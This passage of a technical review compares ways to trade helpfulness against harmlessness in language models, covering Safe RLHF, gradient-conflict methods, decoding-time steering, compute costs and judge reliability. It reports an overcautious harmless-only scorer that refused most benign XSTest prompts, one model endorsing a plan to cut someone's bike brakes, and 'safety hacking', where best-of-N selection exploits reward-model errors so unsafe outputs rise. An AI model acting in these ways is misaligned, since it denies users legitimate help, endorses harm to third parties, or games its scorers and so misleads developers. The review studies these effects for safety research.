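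In one example, the models were all trained from the same Gemma base model with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and a user threatened to cut the brakes on an annoying acquaintance's bicycle. AMoPO's model called it a great plan. The weighted-sum model warned that the user could get into trouble, then suggested that the acquaintance might be new to bike maintenance. RACO's model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the acquaintance.

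GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with harmlessness as the priority. Across four models and two rival methods, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and between 47% and 71% with equal weights. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, where a win rate from about 39% to 61% could be chance. RACO's win rate was above that range in four of the eight pairings of model and rival method at the higher weight, and in two of eight at equal weights. Chen and colleagues also chose a different value of c for each type of model, which gave RACO a setting to tune that the weighted sum didn't have.

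RACO's main theorem is that, with a small enough step size, any point it converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, Σ wᵢ Lᵢ, where the weighted gradients sum to zero. This holds because the correction is always shorter than g₀, so the update can be zero only when g₀ is. Such a point is also Pareto-critical, so no small step from it improves every objective.

This is reassuring for a user who chose the weights deliberately, but plain gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same target points. RACO can do better only by reaching a different one of those points or by converging faster. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster convergence than plain descent, since its bound on the remaining gradient grows with 1/(1 − c²), a factor of about 2.8 when c = 0.8. It also assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches.

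A toy calculation in the paper shows how the speed can change over time. In it, two objectives conflict completely on two prompts, and the user weights the objectives at 5% and 95%.

| Method | Weighted loss after 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted descent | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Conflict-averse descent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO (with the cap) | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The older method was slower because it gave 69% of its correction to the objective with a 5% weight. The cap fixed most of this. RACO's correction pointed in almost the same direction as g₀, so its early lead over plain descent probably came from taking a longer step. After 100 steps, plain descent had the lowest weighted loss but had also sacrificed the minor objective the most.

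### The case for a well-chosen weight

Two studies from 2022 suggest that researchers often overestimate the benefit of handling gradient conflicts. One of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues), compared PCGrad, MGDA and similar algorithms with simply adding up the losses, on image tasks and a reinforcement-learning benchmark. No algorithm consistently beat the plain sum once standard safeguards against overfitting and instability were added to it. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these algorithms work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

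Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran a more direct test. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace the frontier that weighted sums of the two losses can reach. PCGrad, MGDA and three other algorithms all reached that frontier but never surpassed it. In most runs, the weights the algorithms effectively gave the two tasks hardly changed during training.

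Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, ran at a similar speed and did better on both languages. Xin and colleagues attribute many published gains to poorly tuned baselines. Results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds, so repeating a run with new seeds won't reveal a poorly tuned baseline.

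These experiments didn't test helpfulness and harmlessness, which may conflict more sharply than French and Chinese. The closest recent test is *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), which used DPO to train models that both interpret and create images. The gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular, so PCGrad had almost no conflict to remove and gave practically the same update as joint training. A developer could likewise measure the angle between the helpfulness and safety gradients before adopting a special algorithm.

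The new results for language models don't yet overturn the older ones. GAPO's main table has no weighted sum with tuned weights, and its second experiment had mixed results. RACO's comparison is better because it sweeps the weights for every method and plots the frontiers, as Xin and colleagues recommend. But it uses small models and few judged prompts, and RACO had an extra setting to tune. In theory, weighted sums can already reach every point on the frontier for an idealised policy with a KL penalty. Handling conflicts most likely helps by making training steadier for a network with limited capacity, but nobody has shown that it reliably makes a model both safer and more helpful than a carefully tuned λ would.

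### Competing tokens in a frozen model

A frozen model has no policy gradient, but the two objectives can still favour different tokens.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, handle this by fine-tuning one copy of the reference model for each objective, then freezing the copies and combining their predictions:

π(v | x, y_<t) ∝ π_h(v | x, y_<t)^w × π_s(v | x, y_<t)^(1−w)

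Here π_h is the copy trained for helpfulness, π_s is the copy trained for safety, and w is the weight on helpfulness. In practice, the software picks the token with the highest value. The table uses invented probabilities for the word after "Car thieves often".

| Next token | Helpful copy | Safe copy | Combined, w = 0.8 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use | 70% | 5% | 52.5% | 26.3% | 7.2% |
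| target | 20% | 45% | 29.9% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| get | 10% | 50% | 17.6% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

With equal weights, "target" wins although neither copy ranks it first, because multiplying probabilities penalises any token to which either copy assigns a very low probability. It stays ahead for any w between 0.13 and 0.64. Outside that range, one copy's top-ranked token wins. The weight w therefore sets the trade-off, as λ does in training, but the software can compare every candidate token directly instead of inferring the effect of a step from two slopes.

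The rule follows from the formula for the best policy. Each ideal copy gives a response the probability π_ref × exp(r/β), up to a constant, so the weighted product is π_ref × exp( ( w·r_h + (1−w)·r_s ) / β ). This is also the best policy for the weighted reward. As with GenARM, the match is exact only for complete responses.

Shi and colleagues tested this method on Alpaca-7B, using one copy trained on labels for better responses and another trained on labels for safer ones. The method generally gave a better trade-off than averaging the copies' parameters, but did slightly worse than MODPO, a variant of DPO that trains a new model for every weighting. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on a weighted reward balanced harmlessness and humour better than the method did. Combining copies lets a developer change the weighting w without training anything, but the software must keep several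 models in memory, and they must share a tokenizer.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) removes the need to choose w. For each block of text, its decoder estimates the weights that would make the combined score lowest, which emphasizes whichever objective is doing badly, and uses them to select a continuation. This added less than 4.5% to the generation time of comparable decoders. In tests with up to ten objectives, the lowest-scoring objective consistently scored higher than it did with equal weights, although its score fell as the number of objectives grew.

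Maximizing the lower of the two scores makes sense only if the scores are comparable. If the safety score is the negative of the cost, the lower score in the car-theft example is −4 for full compliance, 1 for partial help and −1 for refusal, so this rule selects partial help. But a reward model's zero is arbitrary, and adding five points to every reward would make the rule select refusal. A developer who uses this rule to avoid choosing w still weighs helpfulness against safety through the scale of the scores, though less visibly.

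### Conflicts inside the guide

The scorers and guides still need training, and their gradients can conflict too. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained for both often did worse than the specialised ones. Nearly half of the neurons most associated with one objective were also associated with the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained for both moved its scores one way when the activity came from a helpful model and the opposite way when it came from a harmless one.

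Their results give a reason to keep the scorers separate, as Safe RLHF and LARA do. But a specialised scorer can be very one-sided. On XSTest, the harmless-only models were right 98.67% of the time when a prompt called for refusal, but only 5.76% of the time when it called for an answer. A decoder that gave such a scorer much weight would often refuse harmless requests. The reward models used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far smaller than the scorers developers normally use. A larger network may be better able to represent the objectives separately.

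PARM, an earlier test-time method, trains one guide for several objectives and feeds the user's preferences into it. ProSocialAlign adopts this design. As Banerjee and colleagues describe it, the guide's weights are

θ_r(v) = θ_r + α · ( B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(v)A₂ )

where v lists the user's weights for the objectives. The original weights, θ_r, stay fixed. The first product is a small learned adjustment that is the same for all users. In the second, a linear layer turns v into the matrix W₂, so the adjustment changes with the user's preferences. One guide can then serve many weightings, where GenARM would need a separate scorer for each objective.

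PARM's training adds up the losses for all the objectives. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this can worsen performance when the objectives conflict, so ProSocialAlign uses projection instead:

1. Draw a random set of preferences v.
2. Compute the guide's loss and gradient separately for each objective, and multiply each gradient by the user's weight for it.
3. For every pair of conflicting gradients, remove the conflicting part as PCGrad does, taking the pairs in random order.
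4. Average the results and update the guide.

Harmlessness isn't one of ProSocialAlign's five objectives, and the training pairs consist of responses that the researchers had selected or filtered for safety. Projection therefore resolves conflicts between other objectives, such as empathy and truthfulness. ProSocialAlign handles the conflict between helpfulness and harm, which Safe RLHF was designed to address, mainly by subtracting a harm vector from the base model.

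The main measure in the ProSocialAlign experiments is the sum of the rewards for each objective, weighted by the user's preferences. It shows how well responses match those stated preferences. The rewards come from the same reward models that labelled the training data. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, ProSocialAlign with Llama 3 scored 0.763, while a version that trained the guide on the sum of the losses scored 0.576.

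That difference can't be credited to projection alone, because the second version also used the original base model, without subtracting the harm vector. Subtracting the harm vector and using no guide gave 0.673, almost the same as the 0.670 from putting the preferences in the prompt. This suggests that the edit to the base model contributed little by itself, though it may have worked better with the guide. Isolating the effect of projection would require attaching both guides to the same base model.

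Five of the seven methods have exactly the same Llama 3 scores on HEx-PHI as on HarmEval, a different set of 550 questions, which looks like a copying error. The gap was also wide (0.12 to 0.19) on the other three question sets, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the doubtful column.

With Mistral-7B as the base model, combining the gradients using their principal components (the main directions in which they vary) did better than ProSocialAlign's projection on three of the five question sets. On HEx-PHI, for example, it scored 0.638 against 0.597.

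## What does each strategy cost?

Safe RLHF does most of its computation before the model answers any prompts, while controlled generation adds computation to every answer. Which one uses less in total depends on how many answers a developer expects to serve before the requirements change and some of the preparation has to be redone. For a small model, fine-tuning could use less total computation than best-of-20 after about 5,000 answers or after about 240,000, depending mainly on how long training takes.

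### Preparation

Both strategies usually need labels, a reward model and a cost model. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, or 3 to 15 pairs to compare, and their annotators earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. An eight-hour day for all 70 annotators would cost about $3,900 to $5,100 in wages. Renting four GPUs (the processors that train and run language models) for 24 hours would cost about $190 at an assumed $2 an hour each. At this scale, labels can easily cost more than computing, and developers who freeze the model usually still need them. Safe RLHF may need more labels, though, because each new round uses responses from the latest model. Some developers can avoid the expense by using public labels, as Chittepu and colleagues did.

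Reinforcement learning is the step that needs the most memory. PPO with a multiplier works with six networks:

- the policy in training
- the frozen reference model
- the reward model
- the cost model
- two critics, which predict the final reward and the final cost from unfinished text

Dai and colleagues describe the first four networks, and their reward and cost models were as large as the policy. Their method also implies a critic for each score, because PPO needs a prediction of the score to judge whether a token turned out better than expected. Ordinary PPO predicts only one score, so it needs four networks.

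The networks in training take up most of the memory. In a common setup, a trained network needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser records, while a frozen one needs 2. If every network has three billion parameters, the policy and the critics need 144 GB and the other three networks need 18 GB, for a total of 162 GB before any working memory. DPO trains one network and keeps one frozen, so it needs about 54 GB. These estimates are consistent with the hardware Chittepu and colleagues used for three-billion-parameter models. They trained Safe RLHF on four 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs and used two for SafeDPO and for the scorers.

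Du and colleagues count only the scorers and language models that a developer has to train, leaving out the critics and the frozen reference model. Their counts are therefore lower, with three models for Safe RLHF and two for their own method. They ran almost all their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model on a single 96 GB GH200 chip, which they say has too little memory for Safe RLHF.

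Algorithms for conflicting gradients increase the memory required for training. Li and colleagues point out that storing a full gradient for each of m objectives takes m times as much memory as storing one. For a seven-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per number, each extra gradient takes 14 GB, so GAPO compares only the gradients of the last layer.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Suppose a language model with three billion parameters generates answers of 500 tokens, and its reward and cost models are the same size. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so generating one answer takes about 500 × 2 × 3 billion = 3 trillion operations. Best-of-20 generates 20 answers and processes each with both the reward and cost models, so it takes 60 times as many operations.

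For the cost of fine-tuning, assume that Safe RLHF keeps four A100s busy for one day. Chittepu and colleagues report the four GPUs but not the duration, so the day is a guess. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the run takes

4 × 312 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^19 operations

Best-of-20 needs 59 × 3 trillion more operations per answer than a fine-tuned model does, so after about 240,000 answers the extra operations equal those used in training. This estimate leaves out the labels and scorers, which both strategies need, and the operations for reading the prompt. It also leaves out LARA's calibration, which adds little. Writing and scoring 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts takes less than 1% of the operations in the training run, and the 10,000 repeated estimates of λ took about two minutes.

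A service that receives one request a second would reach 240,000 answers in less than three days. Researchers seldom generate nearly that many. Chittepu and colleagues tested their Llama models on 1,024 prompts, and using best-of-20 on those prompts would add less than half a percent of the assumed training cost. Steering can therefore look much cheaper in an experiment than it would be in a popular product.

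The length of the training run is the least certain assumption. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO in 29 minutes on four A100s. Safe RLHF would take longer because it has two more networks, and their run covered only 10,000 responses. The table shows how much the result changes if training takes 29 minutes instead of a day.

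| Alternative to fine-tuning | Operations compared with one plain answer | Break-even if training takes a day | Break-even if it takes 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 with two scorers | 60 times | 240,000 answers | 5,000 answers |
| Best-of-5 with two scorers | 15 times | 1.0 million | 21,000 |
| Two token-level guides, each run once per token | 3 times | 7.2 million | 145,000 |

The last row assumes that the guides cost as much to train as the reward and cost models.

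### Why scoring takes less time than the count suggests

Scoring accounts for two-thirds of the operations in best-of-20, but usually for a smaller share of the time. A model generates tokens one at a time, and the GPU reads all the weights from memory for each one. Three billion weights take up 6 GB, and an A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second, so writing 500 tokens takes at least 1.5 seconds. A scorer processes all the tokens of a complete answer in parallel, so it reads the weights far less often. At 40% of the A100's peak computing speed, the two scorers would score 20 answers in about one second.

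The GPU can also generate the 20 answers in parallel, using each read of the weights for all of them. On an idle GPU, best-of-20 would then take about 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for a single answer. A busy service gains less, because it could answer 20 users in the same 1.5 seconds. In that case, best-of-20 takes about 33 times as much GPU time as a plain answer, and the ratio approaches 60 as the batches grow.

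A fine-tuned model and a model with a token-level guide can both display their answers word by word, but best-of-20 can't display anything until it has written and scored every candidate, so users wait longer to see the first word. Best-of-20 also requires the service to keep both scorers loaded, so the weights take up 18 GB of memory instead of 6 GB.

### Cheaper guidance

ARGS and similar decoders are slow because they call the scorer separately for every candidate token. With ten candidates per step, ARGS made roughly 600 scorer calls to write a summary of about 60 tokens. FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), developed by Rashid and colleagues, needs only one call per token because its scorer outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary at once.

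Training FaRMA's scorer, V, alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The other applies to unfinished text:

½ · ( V(x, y_≤t) − max over z of V(x, y_≤t, z) )²

where z is the next token. This pulls the value of any opening towards the value of its best continuation one token later. An ordinary scorer would need a separate call for each token in the vocabulary to find that maximum. If training succeeds perfectly, V gives the score of the best complete response that could still follow.

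Controlled decoding uses the average instead. In one of the paper's examples, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding scores these openings 0 and 4, while FaRMA scores them 6 and 4. Rashid and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their scorer never ranks an opening below the others if it can lead to the best response. This optimism is a safety risk. If the −6 response were harmful, FaRMA would prefer an opening that the frozen model completes harmfully half the time, and would rely on steering later tokens away from the harm.

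The table gives total generation times in minutes. CARDS, another decoder, writes short segments and rejects those whose reward is too low.

| Method | 100 summaries, 1-billion-parameter model | 50 dialogue replies, 2.8 billion | 50 general replies, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| ARGS | 32 | 26 | 48 |
| PARGS | 31 | 31 | – |
| Controlled decoding | 29 | 27 | – |
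| CARDS | 17 | 20 | – |
| FaRMA | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | – | 3 | – |

FaRMA was about five to six times as fast as ARGS on the two smaller models and about four times as fast on the largest, but it still took roughly twice as long as a fine-tuned model. The times also depend on output length. In dialogue, FaRMA's replies averaged 90 tokens and ARGS's averaged 72, so FaRMA's advantage per token was larger than the times in the table indicate.

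With CARDS, each answer takes longer to generate when the standard is stricter. Raising its reward threshold for summaries from 1.04 to 8.5 increased generation time from 16 to 78 minutes, because the frozen model had to generate more segments before one passed. A fine-tuned model takes the same time per token regardless of the safety budget its developer chose.

However, timings are inconsistent across papers. Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens on one GPU, with a frozen model and a reward model of seven billion parameters each. GenARM took 7.28 seconds and ARGS 7.74, although GenARM also scores the whole vocabulary in one call. CARDS took 87.09 seconds, far longer than ARGS, although it was faster than ARGS in the FaRMA tests. Transfer-Q, which drafts 20 more tokens for each of ten candidates before choosing one, took 130.53 seconds.

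Differences in code probably explain much of the disagreement. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) describes a scorer whose processing of earlier tokens doesn't change when new ones are added, so software can store the results and process only the new token. Without storage, the scorer has to reprocess the entire text for every candidate, which means processing about 250 times as many tokens for a 500-token answer. Scoring the candidates in one batch saves more time. An efficient version of ARGS could therefore come close to GenARM's speed on short texts, even with many more calls.

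In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues used FaRMA's design for their version of CD-Q, which they report decoded faster than ARGS and PARGS. They considered 50 candidates per token and used separate guides for reward and cost, so scoring each candidate individually would take 100 evaluations per token. Guides that score the whole vocabulary at once take only two.

Rashid and colleagues also argue that scorers take less compute to train than language models, but their own timings suggest the opposite. The table gives these timings in GPU-hours, the training time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

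| Base model | FaRMA's scorer | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.7 (A40) | 2.5 (A40) | 1.8 (A100) |
| 2.8 billion | 7.3 (A40) | 2.5 (A40) | 1.9 (A100) |
| 7 billion | 5.9 (A100) | 3.7 (A100) | – |

DPO had an advantage here because it trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. PPO ran on faster GPUs and also needs a reward model, whose training time may not be included. But the figures are no reason to expect savings when the guide is as large as the model it steers.

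A guide adds relatively less computation and memory when it is much smaller than the model it steers. Running a seven-billion-parameter guide beside a 70-billion-parameter model adds about 10% to the operations and to the memory for weights, while best-of-16 multiplies the large model's work by 16. By the earlier rule of 16 bytes per parameter, fully fine-tuning the large model would take about 1,120 GB, or fourteen A100s, not counting working memory. Training the guide would take a tenth of that. Xu and colleagues used seven-billion-parameter guides to steer a 65-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness because they lacked the resources to train the large model.

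### What a change of requirements costs

| Change | Safe RLHF | Best-of-N with LARA | Token-level guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safety budget | Another training run | A new search over stored scores | New weights, then a test of the average cost |
| New definition of harm | New labels, cost model and training run | New labels and cost model, then calibration | New labels and a new guide for harm |
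| Several user groups | Usually one model per trade-off | One λ per group | One set of weights per group |
| New base model | Another training run | New calibration samples | Depends on the guide |
| Access to text only | Needs the provider's fine-tuning service | Works, at N times the output | Doesn't work |

The difference is largest when the safety budget changes. LARA can reuse the calibration responses and their scores, and a new search for λ takes about 12 milliseconds, based on the two minutes that 10,000 searches took. Safe RLHF has to train the policy again, which restarts the count of answers needed to break even. If each training run took a day, a developer who changed the budget every week would have to serve 240,000 answers a week for retraining to use less computing than best-of-20.

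Newer training methods narrow this gap. One-shot alignment can also find a new λ from stored scores, but it then needs another DPO run. Du and colleagues adjusted the multiplier of an existing model in under an hour on four GH200s.

LARA's calibration restricts how far a developer can lower N in best-of-N sampling to save money. Chittepu and colleagues advise keeping N at least as large as the number of responses per calibration prompt, because otherwise λ comes out too strict. A developer who cuts best-of-20 to best-of-5 should therefore calibrate again, perhaps with five of the stored responses for each prompt.

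Changing the definition of harm is expensive under either strategy. If a company decides that broad advice about car theft is now acceptable, its old labels are wrong, and so is the cost model it trained on them. Keeping the language model frozen avoids the final training run, but annotators have just as much relabeling to do.

Guidance can take less memory than fine-tuning when a system serves several groups of users. The usual approach to RLHF with several objectives trains a separate model for each weighting of the objectives, as Li and colleagues note. Ten versions of a seven-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. GenARM could serve the same ten groups with one frozen model and two guides of that size, which take up 42 GB, by changing the weight given to each guide for each request. *PARM* (2025), with its single guide, would need 28 GB. Per token, GenARM with two guides does about three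 times as much computation as a fine-tuned model, and PARM does about twice as much. Fine-tuning can also save memory by storing only a small set of LoRA weights for each group, or by training one adjustable model, as *Panacea* does.

When the base model changes, best-of-N can keep its scorers because they take only text as input, but the budget and the multiplier may not carry over. Chittepu and colleagues set the budget at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the fine-tuned Llama model already had a low average cost. The calibrated multiplier λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Guides trained on preference pairs, such as GenARM's, can also work with a new model that has the same tokenizer. A value function like CD-Q's may need retraining.

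Some developers can reach a model only through a service that returns text. They can't change its weights unless the provider offers fine-tuning, and even then the provider may not support a cost constraint. Token-level guidance requires the probabilities of the candidate tokens at every step, and hidden-state steering requires the network's internal values. Best-of-N requires only the responses, and its price is easy to predict. A service that charges by output length would charge 20 times as much for best-of-20 as for a single response, and the developer would also have to run the scorers.

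## Which strategy does better in direct comparison?

Safe RLHF did better in the most direct comparison of the two strategies, which used small models. In other experiments, the best steering methods have matched fine-tuning. The result depends on which steering method is used, who judges the responses and how well the fine-tuning went.

### The same base model, fine-tuned and steered

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on the Alpaca instruction data to get a reference model from each. They trained all their scorers on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF and best-of-20 used the same reward and cost models, and they trained SafeDPO on the same preference data.

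Each steering method was run with no safety penalty, with the multiplier λ that LARA had calibrated to the budget, and with a larger multiplier. For Llama, these values of λ were 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The test prompts also came from BeaverTails, with 1,024 for Llama and 256 for Qwen. Two seven-billion-parameter scorers from the Safe RLHF project (the Beaver scorers) rated the responses for helpfulness and harm, and GPT-4o-mini also rated both qualities from 1 to 10. The table summarises the results for Llama.

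| Method | According to the Beaver scorers | According to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Best balance of all | Best balance of all |
| SafeDPO | Less helpful than calibrated best-of-20, with similar harmlessness | About level with best-of-20 |
| Best-of-20, λ = 0.6 | Best balance among steering methods | About level with SafeDPO |
| Best-of-20, λ = 0 | Highly harmful | Almost the same as with λ = 0.6 |
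| CD-Q | Less helpful than the reference model, but the most harmless token-level method | Best token-level method |
| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the reference model | Unhelpful, but more harmless as λ rises |

Safe RLHF ranked first under both judges, which is the firmest result here. Their scores differ on how much the safety penalty matters. By the Beaver scores, best-of-20 needed the penalty to avoid harmful responses, but raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed across the three settings. If those ratings are accurate, any gain from best-of-20 comes mostly from choosing among 20 responses, and the calibrated penalty adds little.

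The comparison with SafeDPO needs some caution because Chittepu and colleagues, with no public code available, wrote their own version from the SafeDPO paper's description. They discuss the rankings only for Llama. A chart in the appendix gives the results for Qwen but omits PARGS, which performed much like ARGS on Llama.

### Why the value function beat the other guides

Chittepu and colleagues attribute CD-Q's lead over ARGS and PARGS to how it scores partial responses. Its prefix value function estimates the average outcome of the frozen model's continuations. ARGS uses a scorer trained only on complete responses, and PARGS is based on the assumption that a partial response should get the same label as the complete one.

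The explanation fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the researchers' own version of CD-Q also had a different network design from the other two guides. A language model helped to write that version, and the researchers then checked it.

The steering may also have been too strong. All three methods multiplied the combined score by 2 at each token, whatever the value of λ. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 therefore increased the weight on cost from 1.2 to 4 and left the weight on reward at 2, which strengthened the steering overall as well as shifting it towards caution. Khanov and colleagues had found that too large a weight eventually lowers even the reward that ARGS is designed to raise. A smaller weight might have preserved more helpfulness.

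Newer token-level methods might also do better. Einbinder and colleagues report that their value filter beat other steering methods on both helpfulness and safety, but that comparison doesn't show how it would do against Safe RLHF.

### Which judge to believe

To explain the disagreement, Chittepu and colleagues calculated the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and values of λ. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver scorers. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into one impression of overall quality. Its ratings would then barely show when a method trades one quality for the other, so they recommend the Beaver scorers for measuring the trade-off and GPT-4o-mini as a supplementary check on overall quality.

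This is a good reason to use the Beaver scorers to check whether λ has its intended effect, but a weaker reason to rely on them to judge which method is safer. A low correlation doesn't make the ratings accurate, since random ratings would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation may also be partly real, because a garbled reply helps nobody and a good partial answer to a risky question can be both useful and safe.

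The correlations may also rest on only about 15 points, if each method and setting contributed one pair of averages. With 15 independent points, a measured correlation of 0.13 would be compatible with a true value from −0.41 to 0.60, and a measured correlation of 0.73 with a true value from 0.35 to 0.90, so the two ranges overlap.

A more serious worry is that the Beaver scorers resemble the ones the methods optimised. BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF project share several researchers, and their labels separate helpfulness from harm in the same way. If both sets of scorers learned the same mistakes, a method that exploits those mistakes will look better than it is. Safe RLHF and the steering methods could all benefit from this, but SafeDPO doesn't optimise against a scorer. That might explain why the Beaver scorers rated best-of-20 more helpful than SafeDPO, while GPT-4o-mini rated them equally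 helpful.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give some evidence for this worry. They drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They removed the responses that a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, classified as unsafe, and used a reward model to choose among the rest. They then evaluated the chosen responses with a classifier that had played no part in the selection.

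With the first Beaver reward model, the share of chosen responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came from the reward model. These percentages don't apply to the experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, because LARA subtracts a cost instead of filtering and they trained their own reward model. But as the number of draws grew, a Beaver scorer would have rated the chosen responses as steadily better while an outside classifier classified more of them as unsafe. A comparison of strategies needs at least one judge that is unrelated to the scorers and can distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness.

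### GenARM against DPO

Chittepu and colleagues did not test GenARM, which uses a language model as a reward model, but Xu and colleagues compared it with DPO under closely matched conditions. They fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B-SFT on the same preference data for one epoch each, one as the DPO model and the other as GenARM's reward model, which guided the frozen original. GPT-4 then compared responses to 300 prompts, considering helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insight together.

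| Steering method | Beat DPO | Tied | Lost to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 48.00% | 6.89% | 45.11% |
| CARDS | 37.89% | 8.11% | 54.00% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.00% | 5.44% | 63.56% |
| ARGS | 24.44% | 4.89% | 70.67% |

GenARM's lead of about 3 points is well within the margin of error of about 11 points for 300 prompts, so the fair reading is a draw. The other three methods clearly lost to fine-tuning, so a researcher who tested only ARGS would have concluded that fine-tuning was far better.

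This test gives little evidence about safety specifically, because GPT-4 gave one overall verdict. Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated helpfulness from harmlessness. They trained a guide for each, used the guides to steer Alpaca-7B, and compared the result with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of two rewards, which is close to Safe RLHF with a fixed multiplier. GPT-4 judged responses to 500 prompts, and GenARM achieved a similar range of trade-offs without retraining the model for each weighting. This suggests that good token-level guidance can match fine-tuning on this task, at least for an old seven-billion-parameter model. But the comparison didn't include a model trained under a safety budget.

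GenARM also beat best-of-16 in a test of general instruction following. In the LARA experiments, however, best-of-20 was the strongest steering method. The two findings are compatible because the LARA experiments included only weaker token-level methods.

### Steering Alpaca against training Beaver

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3. They used the Safe RLHF group's reproduction of Alpaca, which is probably the model Beaver-v3 was fine-tuned from. Their results therefore allow a rough comparison between steering Alpaca with InferenceGuard and using Beaver-v3 without it.

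| Model | Steering | Average reward | Average cost | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-500, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | ARGS, λ = 5 | 3.21 | −0.85 | 75.8% | 111 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with trained network | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |

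Beaver-v3 was much safer than best-of-500 and nearly as helpful. InferenceGuard kept more responses within the safety budget than Beaver-v3 and scored higher on reward, but it took about 60 times as long and had a higher average safety cost. ARGS kept as many responses within the budget as Beaver-v3, largely because its replies were very short, and some were gibberish.

These figures are biased toward steering, because the reward and cost models that guided the search were also used to score the results. Beaver-v3 came from an earlier project and was never trained against that reward model. Even so, best-of-500 did far worse than Beaver-v3 on safety, which supports the LARA finding that Safe RLHF beats best-of-N.

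SafeDecoding has also done worse in tests by other researchers. *EnchTable* (2025), a study of how to keep fine-tuned models safe, tried it on a coding task. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 63.1% to 49.7%, a much smaller improvement than on Vicuna. Adding a fixed safety reminder to the prompt lowered the rate to 27.7%, but reduced the model's usefulness more than SafeDecoding did. *EnchTable* attributes these results to the fact that neither method changes the weights. That explanation is too broad, because GenARM matched DPO without changing the weights. SafeDecoding may simply suit chat better than code.

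### Why Safe RLHF succeeds in one study and fails in another

Safe RLHF had the best balance in the LARA experiments, but it did poorly when Li and colleagues used it as a baseline for GAPO. Its harmlessness score barely changed on one set of prompts and rose only from 5.25 to 5.70 on another, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The LARA, GAPO and original Beaver experiments differed from one another in several ways.

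| | Original Beaver models | LARA comparison (Llama) | GAPO comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned on Alpaca data | Mistral-7B, tuned on UltraChat |
| Training | Three rounds, with new labels and attack prompts | Apparently one round | One run of two epochs |
| Cost model | New in each round | Trained on BeaverTails | The first Beaver cost model |
| Budget | 0, then −3 twice | −4 | 0 |
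| Compared with | Alpaca and earlier Beavers | SafeDPO and steering | Other reinforcement-learning methods |

The budgets are on different scales. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model on comparisons alone, which leaves its zero point arbitrary, so −4 on their scale isn't necessarily stricter than 0 on Li and colleagues'. It is more useful to compare whether each limit had any effect. The limit did affect the LARA experiments, because the calibrated multiplier was above zero, so the best policy without a penalty would have exceeded the budget. In the GAPO experiments, the starting model already met the limit.

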